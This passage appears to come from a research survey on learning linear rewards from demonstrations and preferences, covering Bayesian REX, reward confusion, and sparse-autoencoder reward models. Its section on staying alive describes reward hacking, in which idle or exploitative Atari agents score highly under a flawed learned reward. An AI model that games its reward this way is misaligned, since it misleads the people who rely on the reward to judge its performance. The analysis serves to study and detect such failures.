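Here xₖ and yₖ are the coordinates of keypoint k, the asterisks mark its goal position, and the algorithm learns the eight weights aₖ and bₖ. A separate model predicts how the robot's movements will shift the keypoints. The robot plans movements that lower the cost, and the algorithm adjusts the weights until the predicted keypoints follow the demonstrated ones.

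In a first test, the demonstrations showed an object being moved horizontally, and one of the keypoints was on the background. The algorithm gave small weights to vertical distances and to the background point. Das and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that it identified properties of the demonstrations. But the weights do not show what a demonstrator cares about, because someone determined to keep the object at exactly that height would have produced the same recordings.

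The harder test used a single video of a person moving a bottle sideways and then down to place it on a shelf. Das and colleagues compared the eight constant weights with two versions with weights that change over time, and with a default cost that weights every distance equally. The table gives the mean squared distance from the goal after the robot carried out its plan, so lower is better.

| Robot's starting position | Constant weights | Separate weights for each time step | Weights that vary smoothly over time | Equal weights |
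|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the person's | 41.0 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 27.0 |
| Closer to the shelf | 3.6 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 15.8 |

From one starting position, constant weights did as well as the other weights. From the other position, they did worse than the default cost, which was not learned from the video. The time-dependent weights emphasised sideways distance in the first half of the movement and vertical distance in the second.

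A cost with time-dependent weights is still linear if the distance at each time step counts as a separate feature, but ten time steps then need 80 weights instead of eight. It also makes the preference depend on elapsed time, so a robot that moved more slowly than the person would start lowering the bottle before it reached the shelf. A feature for whether the bottle is over the shelf would avoid this problem, but the encoder does not produce one. The experiment is small, with one demonstration and two starting positions, but like the almond example, it suggests that even a simple household task can need more than a fixed weight on each learned feature.

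### Sixty-four features for Atari games

*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) fits a linear reward to features of whole game screens. Its method, Bayesian REX, learns from 12 recordings of a game and pairwise rankings of those recordings. The recordings showed RL agents at early stages of training, and the rankings came from the true game scores. Brown and colleagues hid the on-screen score and number of lives so the encoder could not read them.

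The method has four steps.

1. Train an encoder that turns four successive frames into 64 numbers. Four of its losses need no labels: reconstruction, forward prediction, inverse dynamics, and predicting how many time steps separate two frames. The fifth is a ranking loss, which rewards the encoder for features whose weighted sum is higher in clips from the better recording.
2. Freeze the encoder, and add up its 64 features along each recording τ to get the totals Φ(τ).
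3. Sample many weight vectors w for the reward w·φ, favouring those that agree with the rankings.
4. Train a new RL agent on either the average of the sampled rewards or the single most probable one.

In step 1, Brown and colleagues used only one layer in each network that predicts actions, time gaps, rankings or future features from the encoder's output, to encourage features that are useful in weighted sums. This is a sensible precaution for a linear reward, since a deep network could extract information from that output that no weighted sum can.

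For step 3, the probability that recording j ranks above recording i is

P(j above i) = exp(w·Φ(τⱼ)) / (exp(w·Φ(τᵢ)) + exp(w·Φ(τⱼ)))

The sampler starts from a random weight vector w of length 1, changes it slightly at random, and rescales it to length 1. It always accepts the new weights if they make the rankings more likely. Otherwise, it accepts them with a probability equal to the new likelihood divided by the old one. After many steps, the weights it has visited approximate the posterior distribution.

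The linear form makes sampling fast. The totals Φ(τ) never change, so scoring a new w on the 12 recordings takes 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications. A laptop produced 100,000 samples in about five minutes. Standard Bayesian IRL has to train an RL agent for every candidate reward, so a single sample would take more than ten hours on a graphics processor.

An earlier method, T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation), uses the same kind of ranking loss but trains the whole reward network on it and returns one reward instead of a distribution. The table compares average game scores. The adversarial method GAIL cannot use rankings, so it received ten recordings comparable to the best ones given to the other methods.

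| Game | Best recording | Bayesian REX, average reward | Bayesian REX, most probable reward | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 3,336 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 | 221 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 | 587 | 0.3 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 | 1,033 | 370 |

Both versions of Bayesian REX beat the best recording on all five games, and the version using the average reward beat T-REX on three. An agent trained only to match features would have copied the recordings' mistakes. The rankings show which differences between recordings are improvements, so the new agent can improve further in the same ways.

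#### How much the rankings determine

When the features are known and few, rankings can determine the weights well. Brown and colleagues also tested Bayesian REX on small grids with four known features, using random walks ranked by their true reward. The resulting policy fell short of the best possible return by an average of 1.78 with two walks, 0.019 with ten, and 0.006 with 20.

Each Atari reward had 64 weights and was learned from only 12 recordings. Twelve recordings can determine at most 11 directions in the weights, just as three trips can determine at most two weights. The 66 pairwise rankings therefore leave at least 53 of the 64 directions undetermined.

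In Enduro, a racing game, the average reward led to a score of 488 and the most probable reward led to 135, although both came from the same features and the same rankings. Chance differences in RL training may account for part of the gap.

### Whether the labels were necessary

Brown and colleagues repeated the Atari experiment with encoders trained on either only the ranking loss or only the four self-supervised losses. They then fitted the weights to the rankings in every case, so only the source of the features changed. The paper's tables are inconsistent about which scores for the combined losses are for the average reward and which are for the most probable reward, so the table below gives the higher of the two for each encoder.

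| Game | Best recording | Self-supervised losses only | Ranking loss only | All five losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 180 | 4,276 | 5,870 |
| Breakout | 32 | 367 | 410 | 393 |
| Enduro | 84 | 0 | 479 | 488 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 683 | 675 | 735 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 396 | 1,482 | 1,119 |

The combined losses did better than the self-supervised losses alone on every game. On Beam Rider, Enduro and Space Invaders, agents using the features learned without labels played worse than the best recording, and on Enduro the agent scored nothing. The ranking loss alone avoided all these failures. Adding the self-supervised losses to it raised the score on three games and lowered it on the other two, though some of these changes were small.

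Bayesian REX's best features had already been trained on the rankings to reflect what counts as good play, so the method is not an example of a linear reward on features learned by self-supervision alone. This is evidence against the idea that unlabelled features are enough. In most games, the ranking loss used tens of thousands of pairs of clips, so it could shape the encoder in far more detail than the 66 comparisons of whole recordings could shape the weights.

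Breakout may have been easier for features learned without labels because a player scores by knocking out bricks in fixed positions. The number of missing bricks is therefore close to a weighted sum of pixels, which many encoders would preserve. In Enduro, the score depends on overtaking cars that move around the screen, and this is harder to express as a weighted sum.

Brown and colleagues also examined what the features respond to. In Enduro, some features rise when the player overtakes a car, and others fall when a car overtakes the player. Both events change the score. In Space Invaders, the decoder's reconstructions showed the enemy ships but tended to leave out the player's own, although inverse dynamics should lead the encoder to retain it. They suspect that the features did encode the player's ship but the decoder did not use that information. These observations do not show which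 losses produced which features.

The test was also hard for self-supervised learning, because the encoder learned from the same 12 recordings of weak play. An encoder trained without labels on thousands of hours of the game, including good play, might have done better. The scores are averaged over 30 games per learned reward, which does not show how much they would change if the encoder or the agent were retrained.

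### A reward for staying alive

The posterior distribution can help detect reward hacking, in which an agent exploits errors in the learned reward. For each agent, Brown and colleagues estimated the 64 feature totals once and multiplied them by every sampled w to get a distribution of predicted returns. The mean is the agent's predicted performance overall, and the 5th percentile is its predicted performance under the less favourable rewards that still fit the rankings.

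They applied this to an agent that never acts, which in some games survives for a very long time without scoring. The table compares this agent with the best of four partly trained agents.

| Game | Agent | Mean predicted return | 5th percentile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Partly trained | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider | Does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout | Partly trained | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
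| Breakout | Does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Seaquest | Partly trained | 55.8 | 25.3 | 888 |
| Seaquest | Does nothing | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 0 |

In all three games, an agent that does nothing has a higher mean total predicted reward than one that plays competently. Better players usually survive longer, so a function that gives a small reward at every time step agrees with the rankings. In Beam Rider, the idle agent's predicted reward is about 0.001 per step, compared with 0.019 for the partly trained agent, but it lasts for 99,994 steps instead of 2,965, so its total is higher.

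The 5th percentile flags the idle agent in Beam Rider, where the sampled rewards give it widely different scores. It fails to do so in Seaquest, because even the pessimistic rewards score doing nothing far above playing. In Breakout, it wrongly places a skilled agent far below the idle one. The skilled agent, trained on the most probable reward, had a true score of 401 but a 5th percentile of −370, compared with 1.0 for the idle agent. None of the recordings had scored more than 32, so the reward was learned without examples of either skilled play or doing nothing.

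A few more labels corrected these errors. In Seaquest, Brown and colleagues added one recording of the idle agent, ranked below the rest, and the idle agent's mean fell from 2,472 to −322. In Breakout, they added one recording each of the idle agent and the skilled agent. The skilled agent then had the highest mean and 5th percentile, and the idle agent had the lowest. They did not retrain the encoder, so the features could already distinguish idling from playing, and the original mistake was in the weights.

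The learned reward also failed to separate survival from skill when a person played. In Space Invaders, a player who hid behind a barrier without shooting scored 0, but had a higher predicted return than one who shot at only some of the aliens and scored 315. The order of the predicted returns reversed when the comparison covered only the first 600 steps of each game.

An agent can also exploit a learned reward in ways that are less obvious than idling. Over the first 2,000 steps of Beam Rider, an agent trained on the learned reward scored 649, while one trained on the true score reached 2,135. Yet the learned reward was almost twice as high for the first agent, at 68.1 against 36.7, because that agent had learned behaviour that the reward overvalues. The 5th percentile was also higher for the first agent.

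### Features that only go along with the goal

Survival in these games correlates with the goal but isn't the goal itself. Researchers call the resulting mistake causal confusion, or reward confusion when it affects a learned reward. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) mentions the video game CoinRun, in which the coin is always on the right. An agent can learn to run to the right instead of getting the coin, and nothing in its training will reveal the difference. A linear reward on both features has the same problem, as it did with trip time and fuel use.

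Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this kind of error systematically. They found that irrelevant features, mistakes in the stated preferences and missing information about the state can all make it worse. Optimising a mistaken reward tends to lead the agent into situations unlike the training data, where the predicted reward is high and the true reward is low. The Beam Rider agent follows the same pattern. They studied rewards learned from preferences, but demonstrations can contain the same correlations.

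A richer encoder may increase this risk because, while it is more likely to contain the features an expert cares about, it also contains more irrelevant ones that happen to fit the data. A designer can remove some of these by hand, as Brown and colleagues did when they hid the score, but must know in advance what to look for.

Imitation without a fixed linear reward faces a similar difficulty. Jaegle, Sulsky and colleagues tested this in *Imitation by Predicting Observations* (2021) by adding 8 or 16 random binary digits to a simulated robot's state as distractors and keeping them constant throughout each episode. The expert's recordings contained only a limited set of digit patterns, while the learner could encounter any. The digits stood in for something like the appearance of a room, which may differ between where people record demonstrations and where a robot works. However, the inputs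 were joint positions and velocities, so the experiment did not test images.

They compared GAIfO, the adversarial method that learns from states alone, with their own method, FORM. FORM trains one model to predict the expert's next observation from the current one, and another to predict the learner's. Its reward for moving from x to x′ is

r = log p_expert(x′ | x) − log p_learner(x′ | x)

GAIfO's classifier can distinguish the learner from the expert by an unfamiliar pattern of digits, regardless of what the robot does. FORM evaluates only whether the change from x to x′ is typical of the expert, and the digits never change within an episode. With 8 digits and only 10 of the 256 possible patterns in the expert's data, FORM maintained its performance, while GAIfO's dropped significantly even with extra regularisation. With 16 digits, GAIfO's performance dropped further, while FORM still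 did well on most tasks. Without the distracting digits, FORM and the regularised GAIfO performed about equally well.

If each digit were a separate feature, these distractors would not affect which behaviour is best under a weighted sum, because they would add the same amount to the reward at every step and all the episodes had the same length. They could affect it if the encoder mixed the digits with the robot's movements. They could also affect it if the length of an episode depended on the agent, because a constant reward would then become a reward for staying alive, as in the Atari games.

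FORM also shows how hard it is to choose a model without the true reward. Jaegle and colleagues report that the expert model's accuracy on its training data poorly predicted how well the robot would later imitate, so they had to train the imitator as well to find out. A developer choosing between encoders by their self-supervised losses may have the same problem.

### Encoders trained beforehand

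The Atari encoders learned from 12 recordings of one game. An alternative is to train an encoder on many tasks and reuse it. *Inverse Dynamics Pretraining Learns Good Representations for Multitask Imitation* (Brandfonbrener, Nachum and Bruna, 2023) tested this on six collections of simulated tasks, with images as the only observations. Most of the tasks involved a robot arm, for example opening a door or moving objects in a kitchen. The encoder trained on demonstrations of many tasks, without task labels. The researchers then froze it and trained a small network on its output to copy the actions in usually ten or fewer demonstrations of one task.

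Inverse dynamics was the only training objective that consistently did better than training a new network from scratch on those few demonstrations. When the earlier data included other demonstrations of the same task, inverse dynamics matched a learner that received the simulator's exact state. Features trained by copying actions did worse, especially when the image did not show which task the demonstrator was doing. If half the demonstrators turn left at a given point and half turn right, a network cannot predict the action from the image alone. The next image shows which way the robot went, so inverse dynamics can still learn from both groups.

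This seems to contradict the Atari results, where inverse dynamics was among the losses that failed without rankings, and the results for the simulated quadruped, where it did badly. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. In manipulation, most of what matters is something the robot moves. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' theoretical argument depends on this too. They assume that a hidden state s changes according to s′ = As + Ba + noise, where a is the action and A and B are matrices. The action is then, apart from the noise,

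a = B⁺s′ − B⁺As

where B⁺ is the pseudoinverse of B, which undoes its effect as far as possible. They argue that an encoder that predicts actions this way can recover the state up to a linear transformation, which would put every linear cost on the state in the span of the features. But the formula uses the state only through B⁺ and B⁺A, which both ignore a car that moves independently of the robot, so a driver's close passes could still disappear.

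The frozen features in this study were also used as input to a policy rather than a cost function. A policy only needs features that help predict what to do next, so good results with a policy do not guarantee that the features capture what the expert wants, which a cost function requires. The small network on top of the features could also combine them in nonlinear ways that a weighted sum cannot.

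The study included two encoders trained on much broader data. One was trained to classify photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and the other, R3M, was trained on Ego4D, a large collection of first-person videos. Neither consistently did better than training from scratch. With the ImageNet features, the network closely fitted the actions in its training demonstrations but predicted actions in new ones badly. The features therefore contained the information the task required, but not in a form that let the network learn a general rule from a few demonstrations. Fitting a linear cost could have the same problem.

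These experiments are from 2016 to 2023, and their encoders were small. The ImageNet and R3M encoders were both versions of ResNet-18, a network with 18 layers, and the Atari encoder had four convolutional layers followed by two more. The failures in these experiments do not rule out that a much larger encoder, or a world model that predicts video over many steps, could represent the gap between two cars or the tilt of a cup well enough for a weighted sum to use it. One test would be to freeze the large encoder before anyone supplies rankings, fit only the weights, and then repeat the experiment with an encoder that the rankings can change. If the two agents scored about equally on games like Enduro, the rankings would still be needed to fit the weights but not to learn the features.

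## What studies of people show about how many desiderata matter

Studies of people have no known true cost to compare with the fitted one. Researchers can test whether the fitted cost predicts choices not used to fit it, whether its weights stay the same in another setting, and whether those weights agree with the reasons people give. A wrong cost can pass the first two tests, as it would for the driver who notices only half of all close passes.

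### Movement and driving

Researchers who study human movement often call IRL inverse optimal control, and their candidate costs include effort and jerkiness. A short calculation shows what an arm reach could reveal. Suppose a person moves a hand a distance D in T seconds, and the hand speeds up and slows down in the same proportions every time. The total squared acceleration, a rough measure of effort, is then proportional to D²/T³. If the person minimises

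cost = T + wD²/T³

the best duration is T = (3w)^(1/4) × √D. One recorded reach determines w, which then predicts every other reach. A person who takes 0.4 seconds to move 10 cm should take 0.8 seconds to move 40 cm. If the second term is instead the total squared jerk, where jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, it is proportional to D²/T⁵, and the prediction for 40 cm is 0.63 seconds.

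A time of 0.7 seconds would contradict both cost functions, but one with all three terms could fit it exactly. With two free weights, that function can fit any time between 0.63 and 0.8 seconds, so the researcher needs a third distance to test it. Even a correct prediction at that distance would not prove that the person minds effort, because fast movements also tend to be less accurate, and a dislike of missing the target might produce similar timings.

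The same difficulty arose with real routes in the Pittsburgh taxi study, where travel time alone predicted them nearly as well as all 22 features. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* notes that distinguishing the preferences of individual drivers may require more expressive features. A feature set that predicts drivers well on average may therefore be too small to describe an individual driver.

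### Features of written answers

Judgements about text provide far more data. Chatbot developers ask people to compare two answers to the same question, then train a reward model, usually a language model that outputs a single number instead of text, to score the preferred answer higher. The model may predict people's choices well, but people cannot tell from the number which qualities of an answer produced it.

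A sparse autoencoder can supply features for such a score without labels. As a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, x, called activations. The autoencoder converts x into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild x:

z = TopK(W(x − b)), x ≈ Vz + b

Here W, V and b are learned, and TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, as in an ordinary autoencoder. Because only a few entries can be active at once, many entries each come to respond to one recognisable thing, such as computer code or flattery.

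*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used these features in an exactly linear reward, r = Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ. Its method, SARM, first trains the autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of a Llama 3 language model, using 50 million sequences of web text. The autoencoder has 16 times as many features as the layer has activations. For the version of Llama with 8 billion parameters, that is 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any one answer. SARM then learns the weights from about 80,000 comparisons.

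A linear reward can compete with a conventional one on RewardBench 2, which tests how well reward models recognise better answers. The largest SARM model scored 73.6, while Skywork-Llama-8B, a conventional reward model with nearly twice as many parameters, scored 71.8.

However, SARM is weak evidence that only a few desiderata matter, or that features learned without labels are enough. It has tens of thousands of weights. Although Zhang and colleagues froze the autoencoder, they trained the layers below it on the labelled comparisons, which could change what the features responded to. When they replaced the trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size, the score fell to 68.4, so the unlabelled training helped, but most of the performance did not depend on it.

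Some of the features seem sensible. One with a weight of +0.00080 responds to calculations and programming, and one with a weight of −0.00088 responds to harmful advice. Another language model, GPT-4o, wrote these descriptions after reading passages that activated each feature, and its descriptions can be too favorable. It linked a feature with a weight of +0.00071 to ethical considerations, but one of the passages that activated the feature only invites the user to ask more questions, so part of what SARM rewards through this feature may be a polite ending.

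#### Selected and random directions

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, used far fewer features and left the language model unchanged. Using an existing sparse autoencoder, they counted how often each feature was active in preferred and rejected answers. They kept the 128 features most associated with preferred answers and the 128 most associated with rejected ones. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and the method measures how strongly a new answer's activations point in each of the 256 directions. A small nonlinear network turns these measurements into a score.

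The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the network predicted correctly with different inputs, using the language model Gemma 2 9B. The first two datasets concern safety and the third concerns truthfulness.

| Input to the small network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All activations | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| Selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
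| Values of the autoencoder's features | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |

The 256 selected directions preserve nearly all the accuracy of the full activations. But random directions are only 1.4 to 2.9 points worse, so high accuracy is poor evidence that the selected features are the ones people care about. The relevant information seems to be spread over so many directions that almost any large sample contains most of it.

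Accuracy also fell when Liu and colleagues kept fewer than 128 features of each kind. A method may therefore need hundreds of learned features even for a narrow question such as whether an answer is safe, though most people would count safety as one desideratum. The truthfulness results are even weaker evidence about trade-offs, because those questions have correct answers.

The selected directions had a small advantage in a later test. Liu and colleagues used each reward model to filter answers that a language model had generated, then trained the language model on the answers that remained. Its score on SafeRLHF was 79.9 with the selected directions and 78.7 with all activations. They attribute the advantage to the generated answers being unlike the original training data. Using fewer features may make a reward more robust, whether or not those features match people's concerns.

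### Thirty-two features per dataset

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, came closer to counting the qualities that affect people's choices. They took seven datasets of compared answers, removed questions with objectively correct answers, and trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each dataset. The input was the difference between the two answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a text. Each autoencoder learned 32 features, of which about four were active for a typical pair. A language model then described the features, and a logistic regression estimated how each one affected people's choices, controlling for the difference in length.

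Movva and colleagues measured prediction by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random pair in which the first answer won than to one in which it lost. Guessing gives 0.5. The 32 features averaged 0.672 and a full reward model 0.766, so the features achieved about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. Using more features made them more redundant and barely improved prediction.

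That is some of the best evidence that a short list can predict much of what people choose. But the levelling off at 32 features may reflect the limits of the embeddings. Movva and colleagues report that the features retain 84% of the embeddings' improvement over guessing, which implies an AUC of about 0.705 for the embeddings. Compressing them to 32 features therefore accounts for only about a third of the gap to the full reward model. The rest of the gap was already present in the embeddings, so adding more features computed from them in the same way would not close it.

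The features partly agree with the reasons people give for their choices. In the Community Alignment dataset, some annotators explained their decisions in writing. A language model judged that 60.4% of 5,000 explanations matched at least one feature active for that pair of answers, compared with 33.3% for a random set of inactive features. People may not know why they chose an answer, but this is a useful check that does not depend on predictive accuracy.

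#### What the features reward

The table lists some of the features. The effect is the average change, in percentage points, in an answer's chance of winning when it has the feature.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Effect | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
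| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 | 10% |
| Reddit | Slang or informal language | +7 | 10% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |

On LMArena, a public site where visitors vote between chatbots' answers, voters dislike refusals more than any other feature the method found. When Movva and colleagues checked examples, the refused requests were often toxic and the winning answer often contained unsafe content. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, annotators preferred the answer that refused. Jokes and informality help an answer on Reddit and LMArena but count against it in HH-RLHF and PRISM. A short list of features may be enough for each dataset, but the lists differ, and so do the weights on the features they share.

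The result for sustainability shows why such weights are hard to interpret. After reading the examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that the annotators disliked answers that brought up sustainability because the topic had nothing to do with the question. Indifference to the environment seems less likely, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centre or left. A reward with a fixed negative weight on sustainability would predict these choices well, but it would wrongly penalise a relevant answer to a question about pollution.

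### Style as a shortcut

Given the preference for headings and lists, some of the predictive signal may come from presentation. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) tested how much in *The Anatomy of Alignment*. They trained a small adapter to turn a language model's sparse features up or down so that the preferred answer in each comparison becomes more probable than the rejected one. They then switched off the adapter's control over different groups of features and measured how much the training loss rose.

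| Features removed from the adapter's control | Loss, 2B model | Loss, 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Ethics, safety and honesty | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style and formatting | 5.12 | 3.21 |

The adapter depended much more on style features than on features related to ethics, safety and honesty, especially in the smaller model. The number of features does not explain this, since the larger model had 1,889 style features and 2,920 features related to ethics, safety and honesty. However, a language model sorted the features, and its groupings agreed only moderately with human judgements.

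The comparisons in this experiment came from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which AI systems rated the answers, so the result is only indirect evidence about people. Human voters on LMArena prefer headings and lists, which is evidence for the same conclusion.

The 9B model also shows that a system can learn the comparisons without learning to write good answers. With the adapter, it had a lower training loss than a model whose parameters had all been trained on the comparisons. But on a separate test of open-ended writing, judged by another AI model, the adapter lowered its win rate from 34.7% to 0.2%. Ferrao and colleagues suggest that the adapter pushed style features to such extremes that the text became incoherent. Training a new adapter without access to style features raised the win rate to only 5.6%.

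### Individual weights on shared features

Averages over thousands of annotators can hide people with opposite preferences. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered an answer's chance of winning by 48 points, the strongest dislike in the dataset. Yet Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs. They also fitted a separate weight on this feature for each annotator, using up to 16 of that person's conversations. The gain was small, up to 1.1% in AUC on the same person's other conversations, but they adjusted only one weight.

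Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, let all the weights vary. Person h's reward for answer y to question x is

r_h(x, y) = w_h·φ(x, y)

where everyone shares the features φ and each person has their own weights w_h. The method learns both from comparisons that record who made them. It then freezes φ and uses a few comparisons from a new person to fit that person's weights. The structure is the same as that of a frozen encoder in IRL, but here the features come from preference labels.

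Barreto and colleagues tested the method on artificial users. They defined 13 measures of an answer, such as its length and number of adverbs, and each user either liked or disliked each one, with a weight of +1 or −1. After ten comparisons from a new user, a model with 32 learned features predicted about 70% of that user's other choices. These users never made mistakes, so a model that used their true weights would have reached 100%. Some of the shortfall was unavoidable, because ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 1,024 of the 8,192 possible users.

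The model handled differences between users best when it learned at least 32 features, although only 13 measures determined the users' choices. A learning algorithm may need more features than there are desiderata because nothing makes it assign one feature to each. The number of learned features that works best is therefore a poor estimate of how many things people care about.

How the features were learned also affected the result. Barreto and colleagues trained another model on the same comparisons without labels for who had made them, then refitted only its last layer for each new user. It predicted no better than a model without personal adjustment. Features that predict the average person can lose the information that distinguishes one person from another, and refitting the weights cannot recover it.

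They also derive an upper bound on the method's prediction error for new people. Adding raters brings this bound to zero, but collecting more comparisons from the same raters never does. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each comes from a new rater, so a large dataset from a few people may be a poor basis for features meant to serve everyone.

A more realistic test used existing reward models in place of users. Barreto and colleagues' method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases after 50 comparisons. But each reward model had learned from many people, so it represented a group. The researchers had also removed every example on which two or fewer reward models disagreed with the majority, which makes differences look more common than they are. Neither test shows how many features real individuals need.

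### Is sparsity measured or assumed?

Many methods assume that people's rewards are sparse, meaning that only a few features affect the reward. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, use this assumption to learn from fewer comparisons. They ask a person which of two options is better and which features mattered, then treat every feature the person did not mention as irrelevant to that choice. They create new training examples by swapping the values of the unmentioned features and keeping the same answer.

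In the main experiment, simulated users judged mushrooms with six features, such as colour, smell and weight. The researchers chose whether one, three or six of these features affected the reward. Their method learned the reward from fewer comparisons than the alternatives did, and its advantage was greatest when only one feature mattered.

Peng and colleagues describe the sparsity of real rewards as a "belief", citing Bajcsy and co-workers (2018), and do not test it in their own experiments. They recruited 36 people for the mushroom task, but gave them reward functions and taught them to calculate each mushroom's score. In another task, about booking flights, people described preferences in their own words, but researchers had generated these preferences at random. The experiments show that the method works well if rewards are sparse, but not how many features affect people's own rewards.

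The method can also make a reward look sparser than it is. Suppose a driver chooses a 20-minute trip with no close passes over a 30-minute trip with one, and explains only that it was quicker. The method swaps the number of close passes between the two trips and assumes the driver would still choose the quicker one. This may be true, because ten minutes is a large saving. But a less cautious version would let the unmentioned feature take any value, which implies that the driver would accept 50 close passes. Peng and colleagues used the cautious version in their experiments.

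To measure sparsity, researchers would have to let people choose by their own preferences among options that differ in many ways. They could then fit each person's choices with increasing numbers of features and record when predictions of new choices stopped improving. Movva and colleagues ran a similar test, but they pooled data from many annotators. In pooled data, a feature that matters a great deal to a few people looks much like one that matters slightly to everyone.

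### Rare concerns and average accuracy

Even a perfect measure of predictive accuracy would not show how many things people care about. Suppose that on one journey in 200, the quickest route passes a school as children are leaving, and a driver would take a much slower route to avoid it. A model without a feature for this predicts 90% of ordinary journeys correctly but gets every school journey wrong, so its accuracy is 89.55%. A model that does equally well on ordinary journeys and gets every school journey right reaches 90.05%. A researcher who keeps only features that noticeably improve accuracy would probably drop this one.

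The two models differ far more in the harm they do. If an ordinary mistake is as bad for the driver as losing one minute, and a mistake near the school is as bad as losing 1,000, then mistakes near the school account for 98% of the first model's total harm. A few features can therefore predict most of people's choices even when people care a great deal about other things.

Some concerns do not appear in the data. Movva and colleagues point out that comparisons can reveal a preference only if the two answers differ in the relevant way. Annotators for the PRISM and Community Alignment datasets were given the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differed mainly in tone, style and willingness to respond. For Community Alignment, one model was asked for four answers with diverse values, and these differed more in what they recommended.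 The features that seem to matter therefore depend partly on who wrote the options. Recorded driving has the same limitation, because careful drivers rarely get into situations that would reveal their strongest concerns.

A reward model may have a serious fault that the usual scores barely reflect. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on votes from LMArena and tested it on RewardBench 2. It was right on only 8.9% of the safety questions, compared with 25% for guessing. They then reversed the votes in the 1,000 comparisons that most strongly activated the feature for refusals. Accuracy on safety rose to 46.2%, while accuracy on the other questions stayed within the margin of error, so the other questions alone could not have distinguished the two models. The experiment does not show that the voters had a hidden concern for safety, because they had chosen the unsafe answers and it was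 the researchers who decided that safety should count for more.

An overall score can rise even when safety, one of its components, declines. SARM scored 1.8 points higher overall than Skywork-Llama-8B on RewardBench 2, but 2.9 points lower on safety (91.3 compared with 94.2). Gains in other categories, including 7.9 points on questions with several equally good answers, more than offset the lower safety score.

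Researchers can learn more about a rare concern by choosing comparisons that involve it. When Movva and colleagues fitted personal weights for paragraphs and lists, the model learned more from conversations that differed strongly on this feature than from the same small number of random ones. A similar approach could reveal how much a driver would give up to avoid the school, but only if someone thought to ask about it or the encoder had a feature that responds to it.
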